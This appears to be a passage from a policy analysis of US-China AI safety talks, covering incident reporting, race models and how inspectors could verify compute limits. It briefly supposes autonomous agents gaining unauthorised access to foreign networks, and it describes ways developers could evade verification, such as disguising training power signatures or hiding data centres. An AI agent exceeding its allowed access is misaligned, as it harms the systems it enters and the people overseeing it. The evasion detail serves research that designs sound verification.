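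Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, for about an hour. According to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi asked for closer coordination on AI safety risks and repeated his point about human control. The next day Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails". According to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), nobody had announced what the guardrails would look like, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply. Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made using AI. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks included this agreement.

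There is no reliable public account of anything more definite. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* does not mention the dialogue session due that month, so it is unclear whether officials held it. The article says the two sides had agreed in principle to explore the incident channel, which is weaker than the September promise to establish it.

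### Asking about incidents

The incident channel would mostly carry questions about events, such as "Was this agent yours?" Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. The victim's logs may show when the agent entered and which accounts it used, and the company that ran the agent should have logs too. If the answer is yes, the respondent can prove it by giving details the victim has not disclosed, such as the commands the agent ran. A no is harder to confirm, because the company may not have noticed what its agent did, and hackers can route an attack through another country's computers.

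Even a proven yes does not show whether an attack was deliberate. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, says it is unclear how Beijing or Washington would assure the other that it was not carrying out a deliberate attack. A government that had ordered the attack would also say that an agent had escaped.

The timing of the message may help the victim tell an accident from an attack. Suppose the victim thinks the two are equally likely, and that governments report accidents before the victim notices 60% of the time, while attackers claim an accident that early only 5% of the time. An early report would then lower the probability of an attack from 50% to about 8%. Once the victim has complained, both kinds of government will say it was an accident, so the claim is weak evidence. Attackers could also learn to report early,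 after copying whatever they wanted, so the victim would still need to see the company's logs.

Neither government has said publicly what counts as an incident. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, notes that the White House fact sheet leaves the definition open. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, also define an incident by its consequences, including injury, disrupted infrastructure and lost property. Under this kind of definition, a government could choose not to report an agent that entered a power company's network and left without damaging anything. The other government might find the traces months later and wonder why nobody had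 told it. Triolo's trigger, unauthorised access, would avoid this but produce many more messages.

Governments can report only what they know. Triolo thinks the United States and China would first need domestic rules that make large AI companies report serious incidents, and then an agreed threshold for telling each other. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh's assessment of 24 countries found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. In the Medicare breach, OpenAI did not tell Australia about the June break-in until September. If the portal had been Chinese and Beijing had asked about the break-in in July, American officials could have honestly denied knowing about it. Beijing might then have taken the denial for a lie when the truth came out.

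A channel may also stop working when the two governments need it most. In August 2022 Beijing suspended a hotline with the United States after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. The two countries agreed to reopen it in November 2023, but UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* reports that they used it little. If Beijing or Washington cut the AI channel over an unrelated quarrel, the questioner would learn almost nothing from an unanswered question about an agent. Triolo thinks the channel could remain useful in tense periods, but that whether it lasts would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

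### Asking about aims

Officials have described the purpose of the dialogue in several ways. Bessent said on 10 November that both sides expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to Head Topics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026). He had earlier mentioned uncontrollable agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities, as Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, called for the talks to cover "globally applicable rules and standards" as well as risks, according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has ruled out any move towards global governance.

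Another reason for safety talks, according to former American officials cited in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), is that the talks offer Washington insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. The officials may be right, but this also gives Chinese officials a good reason to say little.

Some of what officials say in the dialogue will be easy to assess. If Chinese officials describe a way of testing whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, American scientists can try it. They can't test a statement that China does not intend to dominate the world with AI. The best available check on statements like that is whether the government's conduct fits them.

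Trump has been frank about wanting to stay ahead. After the September summit he said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that he would rather not open its technology to China, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. His administration has acted accordingly. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, it announced rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through overseas data centres. Such rules reduce American companies' sales, so they are better evidence than a speech. The administration has done much less to back up the promise of joint guardrails. On the day he met Xi, Trump told other Asia-Pacific leaders that he opposed anything that would "control or stifle" the technology, as quoted in The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

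Xi says that AI should be a "symphony of international cooperation", and he has promoted open-source models and offered help to developing countries. Some of China's conduct fits that message. Asia Times (2026) reports that China formed AI partnerships with 28 nations in July. But a country that was behind might do all this either to share the technology or to overtake the leader, since free models attract users and take customers from American companies. Beijing also stopped Meta from buying a Chinese-founded maker of AI agents, and the White House accuses Chinese entities of stealing American technology on an industrial scale.

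Both governments endorse "human control", but the phrase is hard to check against what their militaries do. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the Chinese military has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. An army could do this and still have an officer approve every strike. American and Chinese officials would learn more by asking each other how long officers have to reject a machine's recommendation and how often they do so.

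### Is China racing towards superintelligence?

Many arguments for developing AI quickly in the United States rest on the claim that Beijing intends to win a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI) or superintelligence. AGI usually means AI that matches humans at most intellectual work, while superintelligence would far surpass them. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended that the United States set up a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build AGI. One of its members, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI.

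Some Chinese executives have named advanced AI as their goal. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, has described AGI as the company's goal, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that the ultimate aim was superintelligence. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Chinese Communist Party's leading body, called for attention to developing *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which translators often render as "artificial general intelligence".

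The same phrase can mean "general-purpose AI", which would include an ordinary chatbot. Sceptics also point out that Chinese state plans concentrate on putting AI to use. The "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for more than 70% adoption of new AI devices and agents by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. Announced spending also supports the sceptics' view. In February 2025 Alibaba promised at least 380 billion yuan for AI and cloud computing over three years, or roughly $18 billion a year. A month earlier OpenAI and its partners had announced Stargate, an American data centre project worth up to $500 billion over four years, or up to $125 billion a year. Both announcements were plans meant partly to impress investors, and neither covers a whole country's spending.

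Low spending is ambiguous evidence because American export controls limit the chips that Chinese companies can buy. China might spend much less than the United States even if it were racing as hard as it could. Adoption targets are somewhat better evidence, because a government that expected superintelligence within a few years would probably feature it more prominently in its plans, unless it wanted to hide the effort.

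Much of the disagreement is about whether the government shares the companies' ambitions, and whether it would come to share them if AGI looked close. Chris McGuire, a former American security official, says China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up. Beijing could therefore be what Yarhi-Milo calls an opportunistic state, with no crash programme today but ready to start one. A Chinese official could then truthfully deny that the country is racing. It would be more useful to ask what would lead Beijing to concentrate its best chips on a single project, although no official is likely to answer fully.

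Chinese state media and commentators cited by Asia Times say that Washington asked for AI talks because it feared that China was gaining the upper hand, and that it will keep tightening its controls. The economist Cui Fan, quoted in Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), thinks the United States wants to manage risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage. Trump said nearly the same thing on 20 November, when he spoke of safeguards that the two countries could establish together and added, "Whoever wins SI wins."

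A government can want to win and also want to avoid an accident, so the American interest in safety could be sincere even if Cui's reading is right. But that reading gives Beijing a reason to suspect any American proposal for a limit. If the limit would bind China more tightly than the United States, Chinese officials may see it as another export control.

### Words, companies and home audiences

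Researchers use "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than any human, while the White House now uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. If an American official asked, "Are you building super intelligence?", a Chinese official could truthfully answer yes in the White House's sense, because Chinese companies make chatbots, or no in the researchers' sense. Both governments could avoid this confusion by asking about quantities and procedures, such as how many chips the largest planned training run will use and which tests a model must pass before release.

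The official who answers may also not know the answer. If Xi asked Trump about plans for training runs above an agreed limit, Trump would have to find out from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the other companies that train the largest American models. He could speak with more authority about whether he would stop those runs. Beijing has more power over its companies, but its officials may still know much less about next year's models than the engineers do. Each government would do better to bring written answers from its developers to a meeting.

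Leaders also speak to voters and colleagues at home. In September, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that the talks were going on while Trump publicly rejected guardrails. His announcement of joint guardrails in November departed from his usual position, and such a statement normally deserves more weight than a repeated slogan. But voters from both parties had just shown opposition to the unchecked growth of data centres, so the announcement may have carried little political risk for him. Chinese negotiators can't easily tell whether it was a change of policy or a response to the midterm elections.

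### Would truthful answers calm the competition?

Even if these obstacles disappeared and each government answered honestly, the competition might become more dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) explains why, using a model of teams competing to build a powerful AI system.

In the version with two teams, each team has a capability *c* that is equally likely to be any value between 0 and a maximum *μ*. Each team then chooses a level of care *s*, from 0 for none to 1 for as much as possible. Care slows a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the higher score wins. The winner's system is safe with probability equal to the winner's *s*, and otherwise causes a catastrophe for both teams. A team gets 1 for winning safely, 0 in a catastrophe, and 1 − *e* if its rival wins safely, where *e* measures enmity. When *e* is 1, a team thinks its rival's safe win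 is as bad as a catastrophe.

Suppose both teams know both capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader takes care *s*, the follower can win by taking slightly less care than *s* − Δ, which is worth about *s* − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The follower therefore has no reason to undercut the leader as long as:

*s* ≤ Δ / *e*

With an enmity of 1, a leader ahead by 0.1 can take only 10% care, which leaves a 90% chance of catastrophe, while a leader ahead by 1 can take full care.

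If each team knows only its own capability, the equilibrium level of care is *c*/(1 + *e*). If neither team knows even its own capability, the level is *μ*/(2*e*), capped at 1. The table gives the average chance of catastrophe for two sets of values, assuming that a leader who knows its lead takes as much care as it can without being undercut.

| What the teams know | *e* = 1, *μ* = 2 | *e* = 0.5, *μ* = 1 |
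|---|---|---|
| No capabilities, not even their own | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 56% |
| Both capabilities | 42% | 42% |

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman conclude that danger grows as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. The first column follows that pattern. But governments already know something about their own capabilities, so the change from the second row to the third shows the effect of asking a rival. Asking raises the risk in the first column and lowers it in the second, where the teams care less about losing and differ less in capability.

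*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) develops the idea with a model in which a higher score improves a team's chance of winning but need not guarantee it. A race is more decisive if a small lead brings a larger chance of victory, and more decisive races are usually more dangerous in the model. Revealing capabilities can make a race safer or more dangerous. If the teams learn that one is far ahead, the leader can be more careful and the follower gains little by cutting corners. If they learn that the race is close, both have more reason to hurry.

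Honest talks about capabilities could therefore make both countries more careful or speed them up. Trump claims an American lead of at least a year. If he is right and Beijing came to believe it, both countries might take more care, and Chan thinks Trump's confidence in the lead already makes him more willing to talk. If the real gap turned out to be three months, learning this could speed both sides up. Neither government can know which effect the answer will have until it has asked, and by then it is too late to unlearn it.

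Learning about a rival's aims would instead affect enmity, *e*. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman treat *e* as fixed, but in practice it depends partly on what each side thinks the other would do after winning. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.4 and honest answers reduce *e* from 1 to 0.5. The leader can then raise its care from 40% to 80%, which cuts the chance of catastrophe from 60% to 20%. Honest answers would have the opposite effect if they showed that the rival planned to dominate everyone else after winning.

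Sharing ways to make AI safer could help even if neither side learns anything about the other's aims. If a better testing method halved how much taking care slows each team, the same leader could take 80% care with *e* still at 1. The exchange of testing practices that Bessent described might work this way, provided the two governments share their methods but withhold the results that would show how close the race is.

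## Combining questions with independent checks

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI, but they have not agreed to inspect each other's data centres. A government that wants to rely on a rival's answer, or a regulator that wants to rely on a developer's, has to check it. An answer to the sample question about exceeding the training limit is hard to check, because no instrument can measure a plan. The questioner can ask the respondent to turn its plan into commitments about chips, buildings and dates, which inspectors can check.

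### From a promise to a declaration

Suppose a developer answers no. It has 20,000 AI chips, all in one data centre that it has declared to inspectors. The agreement sets the limit in operations, the individual calculations that a training run performs. At their usual efficiency, these chips would need 60 million chip-hours to reach it. The centre can provide about 175 million chip-hours a year, so the developer could break its promise. A run at the limit would take 125 days if it used every chip.

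Inspectors first ask the developer to restate its promise in terms of things they can observe. The developer agrees to keep the chips in that building, log their activity, and list every training run before it begins, with 60 days' notice for large ones. Breaking any of these commitments would probably leave a trace.

The developer then declares how it plans to use the chips, and at the end of the year it declares how it used them:

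| Use | Million chip-hours |
|---|---|
| One large training run, below the limit | 40 |
| Smaller experiments | 20 |
| Serving customers | 100 |
| Idle or under repair | 5 |
| Unexplained | 10 |
| Total | 175 |

Even if the developer secretly added the unexplained chip-hours to its declared run, the run would still be below the limit. If the other figures are right, the developer has kept its promise at this data centre.

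The declaration narrows the search, because inspectors can look for anything that doesn't fit it instead of working out what 20,000 chips did all year. For example, a power meter might show that the chips were training a model on 3 March, but this is suspicious only if the developer had listed them as serving customers that day. Inspectors can also check the declaration against an engineer's memory or an electricity bill, which could almost never contradict a bare "no".

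A declaration also makes a refusal more informative. In the earlier example, 20% of innocent respondents and 30% of guilty ones declined to answer a question, so a refusal was weak evidence. A developer that has agreed to narrow, confidential checks has fewer honest reasons to refuse one. The probability of guilt after the denial was 38.8%. If only 2% of innocent developers refuse a check and 30% of guilty ones do, a refusal raises that probability to about 90%.

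### What the checks have to cover

Baker and colleagues divide the problem into declared and undeclared uses of compute. A developer can cheat on a declared use by describing it falsely, for example by reporting an 80-million-chip-hour run as 40 million. It can also describe the run accurately and hope nobody notices that it breaks a rule. Undeclared uses may take place in a data centre that inspectors know about or in one they don't.

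Inspectors have to cover all of these routes, because a cheat will normally choose the easiest. If inspectors would catch 90% of cheats at the declared data centre but only 30% of those with a hidden one, a determined cheat faces a 30% risk of being caught. A developer might also combine small violations across several routes, which would be harder to spot than one large violation.

A training limit is easier to check than many other rules. Baker and colleagues point out that if a rule covers only model development, inspectors need to establish only that the chips the developer listed as serving customers were not training a model. They don't have to confirm every detail of how the developer serves those customers.

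Finding hidden data centres requires different evidence. Scher and Thiergart propose tracking chips from the factory instead of relying on a search for buildings, partly because few companies make the chips and many small sites can train a model together. Wasil and colleagues suggest using satellite images, customs records, energy data and records of large payments. They also list ways to evade each method, such as using older chips, paying through shell companies, or building underground and pumping the heat into a lake. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines whether thermal, acoustic and visual surveillance could find a data centre on the seabed.

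### Checking the chip-hours

Inspectors can count the chips at the declared data centre and put electricity meters on the equipment that powers the servers. This gives them the total of 175 million chip-hours. They then have to check that the declared work took place and needed as many chip-hours as the developer claims.

Inspectors can check that the declared training took place by rerunning randomly chosen segments on computers they trust and seeing whether the results are approximately the same. Random checks work well against large violations. A hidden run of 60 million chip-hours would use about a third of the centre's annual computing capacity, so the developer would have to falsify about a third of its records. If inspectors check ten records at random and can always recognise a false one, they have a 98.5% chance of finding at least one. Small violations require far more checks. Cankaya,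 Kryś and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* that 3,200 random checks would give a 96% chance of finding fraud that affects one record in a thousand.

It is harder to establish how long the work should have taken. According to Baker and colleagues, chips may do anywhere from less than 1% to around 90% of the work they could do in theory, depending on the task and the software. Suppose inspectors assume 40%, but the developer has secretly reached 60%. It can then finish its declared 160 million chip-hours of work in 107 million, leaving 53 million. A run at the limit needs only 40 million at this efficiency, so the developer could complete a forbidden run even though every result it showed the inspectors was genuine.

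Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors assume a high efficiency, based on the best results from similar data centres. An honest developer with slower software then could not account for all its chip-hours and might look guilty. Inspectors could help the developer improve its software, which would also reduce its electricity bill, but a government may not want to make a rival's AI industry more efficient.

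### The six layers and how ready they are

Baker and colleagues group the possible checks into six layers. Each layer is a set of similar methods that, if fully developed, could by itself cover every route to a violation. The table gives their 2025 assessment.

| Layer | How it could expose an oversized run | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The chips produce signed records of their work | Existing chips are probably not secure enough |
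| Network taps | Devices sample the data that passes between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned equipment |
| Sensors outside the chips | Meters measure activity, and trusted computers repeat some of the work | Methods for interpreting the measurements are incomplete |
| Whistleblowing | Staff report the run | Few people may know, and they may be loyal |
| Interviews | Staff contradict the declaration | Staff may lie well |
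| National intelligence | Spies or intercepted messages reveal the run | Other countries may be unable to confirm the evidence |

The layers that depend on people could start soonest, while fixing the chips could take longest because many hardware flaws are permanent once a chip is made. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million leading chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

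Scher and Thiergart favour limiting the connections between groups of chips, which they think would need only minor changes to existing technology. For example, 128 chips might have fast links to each other and a slow link to everything else. The slow link could carry text to and from customers, but not the much larger volume of data that chips exchange when they train a big model together. Inspectors would need to see the cables but not the developer's code.

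Researchers have made the most visible progress since 2025 on sensors. Gargiulo (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured the power drawn by a single NVIDIA H200 chip and could tell training from customer use and from non-AI work with 97% accuracy. He also tried four ways of disguising training as customer use, but did not claim to have tested evasion thoroughly. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) examines training hidden inside declared customer use on the same type of chip.

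Inspectors could also read the activity counters built into the chips. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026), software using these readings correctly classified every undisguised run on a chip model it had been trained on data from, but it did less well on new chip models. Gargiulo warns that an operator can fake or replay such readings, which is why he measured the power from outside.

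An agreement would probably not put a sensor on every chip. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) therefore studies how to detect training with a single meter on a whole facility's power supply. During training, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results about once a second, so the facility's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. The rhythm drifts when a chip overheats or a network link slows down, so the paper adapts a method from sonar that can follow a drifting signal.

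In simulations, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with a 1% false alarm rate. Kimpson and colleagues then tried eight ways to hide the rhythm. The only one that worked was varying the amount of work in each cycle drastically. This hid up to 73% of five-minute periods, but with a full day of readings the method still detected at least 87% of the disguised runs, with a 0.1% false alarm rate.

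In small training experiments, the disguise also took 93% to 267% more compute to reach the same result. If this held for large runs, the developer in the example would need 116 million to 220 million chip-hours for a disguised run to match an ordinary run of 60 million. Its data centre has only 175 million in total. However, all the power readings came from a model of a data centre, and the method detects a regular rhythm that some other types of work also produce.

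### When the evidence does not fit

Suppose the meter picks up this rhythm for 11 days in March, when the developer had listed its chips as serving customers. Inspectors should first ask what the chips were doing, without revealing what the meter showed. Baker and colleagues note that studies of arms control recommend a permanent commission of experts from both sides to resolve such questions. The developer might reply that it had rented the chips to a university for a climate simulation, a claim inspectors can check.

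If the answer is unsatisfactory, inspectors can concentrate on those 11 days. They might repeat more of the declared work from March, interview the engineers who were on duty, and visit the building. Baker and colleagues would then allow more intrusive methods, such as letting inspectors read code they would normally never see. In an emergency, inspectors could demand that the developer switch off some or all of its chips while they investigate. This would stop a violation at that site but would cost an honest developer a lot of money.

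The agreement should specify in advance what happens if the developer refuses to hand over its March records. Baker and colleagues suggest making a refusal a violation in itself. Inspectors then don't have to prove what the records would have shown. The same rule should cover missing records, or a developer could avoid the penalty by deleting them. A single loss might deserve only a small penalty, since disks fail, but repeated losses should lead to larger ones, because otherwise a developer could hide a large violation behind a series of small, ambiguous ones.

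### How far the checks move the estimate

In the example of the secret training run, 60 innocent developers and 38 guilty ones denied having one, which left the probability of guilt at 38.8%. Suppose all 98 now face a check on their compute, which innocent developers pass 95% of the time and guilty ones pass 20% of the time. Those who pass then face interviews, which innocent developers also pass 95% of the time and guilty ones pass 60% of the time.

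| Stage | Innocent | Guilty | Probability of guilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the question | 60 | 40 | 40% |
| Denies having a secret run | 60 | 38 | 38.8% |
| Also passes the compute check | 57 | 7.6 | 11.8% |
| Also passes the interviews | 54.2 | 4.6 | 7.8% |

The denial contributes very little to this fall. If the questioner had skipped the question and only run the checks, the probability would be 8.1%. The answer is useful mainly because it comes with a declaration, which makes accurate checks possible. The checks also bring the estimates of people who started with different suspicions closer together. The colleague who began at 10% would end at 1.4%, so the gap between the two would shrink from 30 percentage points to about six.

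A failed check is harder to interpret. If a developer fails the compute check, the probability of guilt rises to 91%. If it passes that check and then fails the interviews, the probability is only about 52%, because few guilty developers remain by then and 5% of innocent ones fail the interviews by accident. Inspectors should treat a failed interview stage as a reason to investigate further.

The 7.8% also depends on the two checks being independent, which they may not be. A developer capable enough to fool the power meters may also have prepared its staff for the interviews. Suppose the 7.6 guilty developers that passed the compute check pass the interviews 95% of the time, just as innocent ones do. The probability then stays at 11.8%. The interview pass rate for all violators could still be 60%, because those caught by the compute check would pass only about half the time, so the overall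 rate would not reveal the problem. Finding it would require testing both checks against the same team of skilled cheats.

Hidden data centres cause a bigger problem. The 20% pass rate might be reasonable for violations at a declared data centre, since the simulated power meter missed at most 13% of disguised runs over a day. But suppose half of all violators train somewhere else. Their declared data centres contain no violations and pass 95% of the time, which raises the overall pass rate for violators to 57.5%. Passing the compute check then lowers the probability of guilt only to 27.7%. A questioner would probably gain more from tracking chip sales than from buying a better meter.

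### Whether checking makes answers more honest

These calculations assume that respondents answer as they did before anyone planned to check. Some may become more honest, depending on what they expect the questioner to do after catching a lie.

A developer that has a secret run and wants only to avoid suspicion has no reason to confess unless lying carries an extra penalty. An independent check makes the denials that pass it more reliable, without making this developer any more likely to tell the truth.

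The result can be different when the two sides want nearly the same thing. In the earlier electricity example, a developer needed 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1 and wanted the government to reserve 0.55. The developer's loss was the square of the gap between what it wanted and what it got, so telling the truth cost it 0.05², or 0.0025. If it claims 0.55 and the government believes it, it loses nothing. Now suppose the government discovers a false claim with probability *d* and responds by reserving no electricity at all. The lie then has an expected cost of *d* × 0.55², and honesty is the better choice when:

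*d* × 0.3025 > 0.0025

This is true for any *d* above about 0.8%, so even a very poor check can make this developer honest. The developer can then credibly report an exact figure, where previously it could say only "small", "medium" or "large". If the check also wrongly flags 5% of honest claims, it has to catch about 5.8% of lies to have the same effect.

However, the threat works only if the developer believes it. Reserving nothing would also harm the government, which wants the amount to match the need, so a government that discovered the lie would probably work out the real need and reserve 0.50. The developer would then lose 0.0025 if caught and nothing otherwise, making lying better than honesty for any *d* below 100%. A questioner with a weak check should therefore commit to a firm response before asking.

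Independent checks, like heavy penalties, can also make answers vaguer. Inspectors can partly prevent this by requiring figures in the declaration and treating any blank as a refusal to answer.

### When an inspection reveals too much

A state may reject an inspection that would prove its compliance if the inspection would also reveal information a rival could exploit. Baker and colleagues, citing work by Coe and Vaynman among others, write that verification has historically had to avoid leaks that endanger a state's security. In AI, a list of data centres could help an enemy choose targets. Baker and colleagues think states may accept this risk, since the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. Model weights and training methods are more sensitive, because a rival that obtained them could use them immediately. An inspection could also make a race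 more dangerous by showing both sides that they are nearly level.

One response is for inspectors to ask narrower questions. In the example, they need to know whether any run used more than 60 million chip-hours, not why the developer's model is good. A yes-or-no answer reveals one bit, while a large model's weights can fill terabytes. Baker and colleagues warn that even a few thousand bytes might leak an algorithm. But if a test reports only "fail", inspectors have nothing to follow up and the developer cannot show that the failure was a mistake. The two sides could agree to release more detail after a failure than after a pass.

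Another way to protect a developer's secrets is to have computers examine them instead of people. In what Baker and colleagues call a trusted cluster, the inspectors supply and guard the computers, while the developer guards the room and controls everything that leaves it. The developer loads its models and records onto the computers, which run the agreed tests, and only the result leaves the room. Scher and Thiergart call computing infrastructure that both sides trust "a tall order", and the two governments would need to start building it well before they needed it.

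Cankaya and colleagues have designed a device that would supply evidence to such a facility. It sits on the cables between a data centre and the outside world and computes a hash of everything that passes through, like the hash inspectors take of a declaration during interviews. Inspectors receive only the hashes. The developer can use a simple optical splitter to watch the line that carries them and make sure nothing else gets out. Inspectors later pick some of the hashes, and the developer has to produce the matching data inside the trusted facility.

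This device would make it much harder to get the finished model from a forbidden run out of the building unnoticed, but it would not stop the run itself. It works only if inspectors also make sure no other cables or transmitters lead outside, and it does nothing about hidden data centres. Cankaya and colleagues have not built it yet, but they expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months.

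Cryptography may eventually offer stronger guarantees. A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer prove a statement about a computation without revealing the data behind it. In early 2025, Baker and colleagues estimated that proving the output of one medium-sized language model took about 500,000 times as much computing as producing it. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) still treats this overhead as the main problem. It compares these proofs with sealed areas inside chips, which are fast but require trust in the manufacturer, and with repeating parts of the work, which takes little computing but gives only statistical confidence. Chinese inspectors might not trust a sealed area in an American chip, so repeating the work is probably the more practical choice for the two countries for now.

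### Plans that nobody has acted on

All of these checks examine what people and machines have already done. If the developer's managers decide on an oversized run but order nothing and tell nobody, no check will reveal the plan.

Asking more often can, however, shorten the time a changed plan goes unnoticed. If an honest developer declares its plans every 90 days, a change goes unreported for 45 days on average and almost 90 at worst. With monthly declarations, the average falls to 15 days. Baker and colleagues expect the cost of checking to rise roughly in line with its frequency. They also doubt that saving a few hours would help much when governments need days to discuss what they have learned.

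A dishonest developer can repeat its old declaration, so the agreement also needs a notice period. Under the 60-day rule in the example, an honest developer that changes its mind has to announce the new run two months before it starts. Its rivals can use that time to ask questions, object or change their own plans. A dishonest developer that starts the run without notice breaks the agreement on the first day.

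Without this rule, the developer would not break the agreement until its run passed the limit on day 125. Before then, inspectors who noticed the training could not prove a violation, because the developer could say that it planned to stop in time. With the rule, they only need to show that the developer is training a model it did not list, which they might learn from a power meter within a day or so. This would give other governments about four months' extra warning. Wasil and colleagues want verification to expose a violation before the violator gains a meaningful advantage, and a notice period makes this much more likely.

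Notice periods cannot delay a developer that is willing to ignore them. If its chips are already connected and ready, it can start an oversized run the same day it decides to. Limits on the connections between chips would help because the developer would first have to rewire the data centre, and inspectors with cameras in the building could see this physical evidence of the plan before the run began.

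These requirements would burden honest developers. Advance notice of a large run is valuable to competitors, so developers should be able to file it confidentially with the inspectors. A 60-day wait is also long in a field where plans change often. To avoid it, a developer might list every run it could conceivably want and then carry out only a few, which would make the list useless as a guide to its intentions. Inspectors could prevent this by requiring that the listed runs together fit within the data centre's 175 million chip-hours a year, so that listing one run means giving up another.
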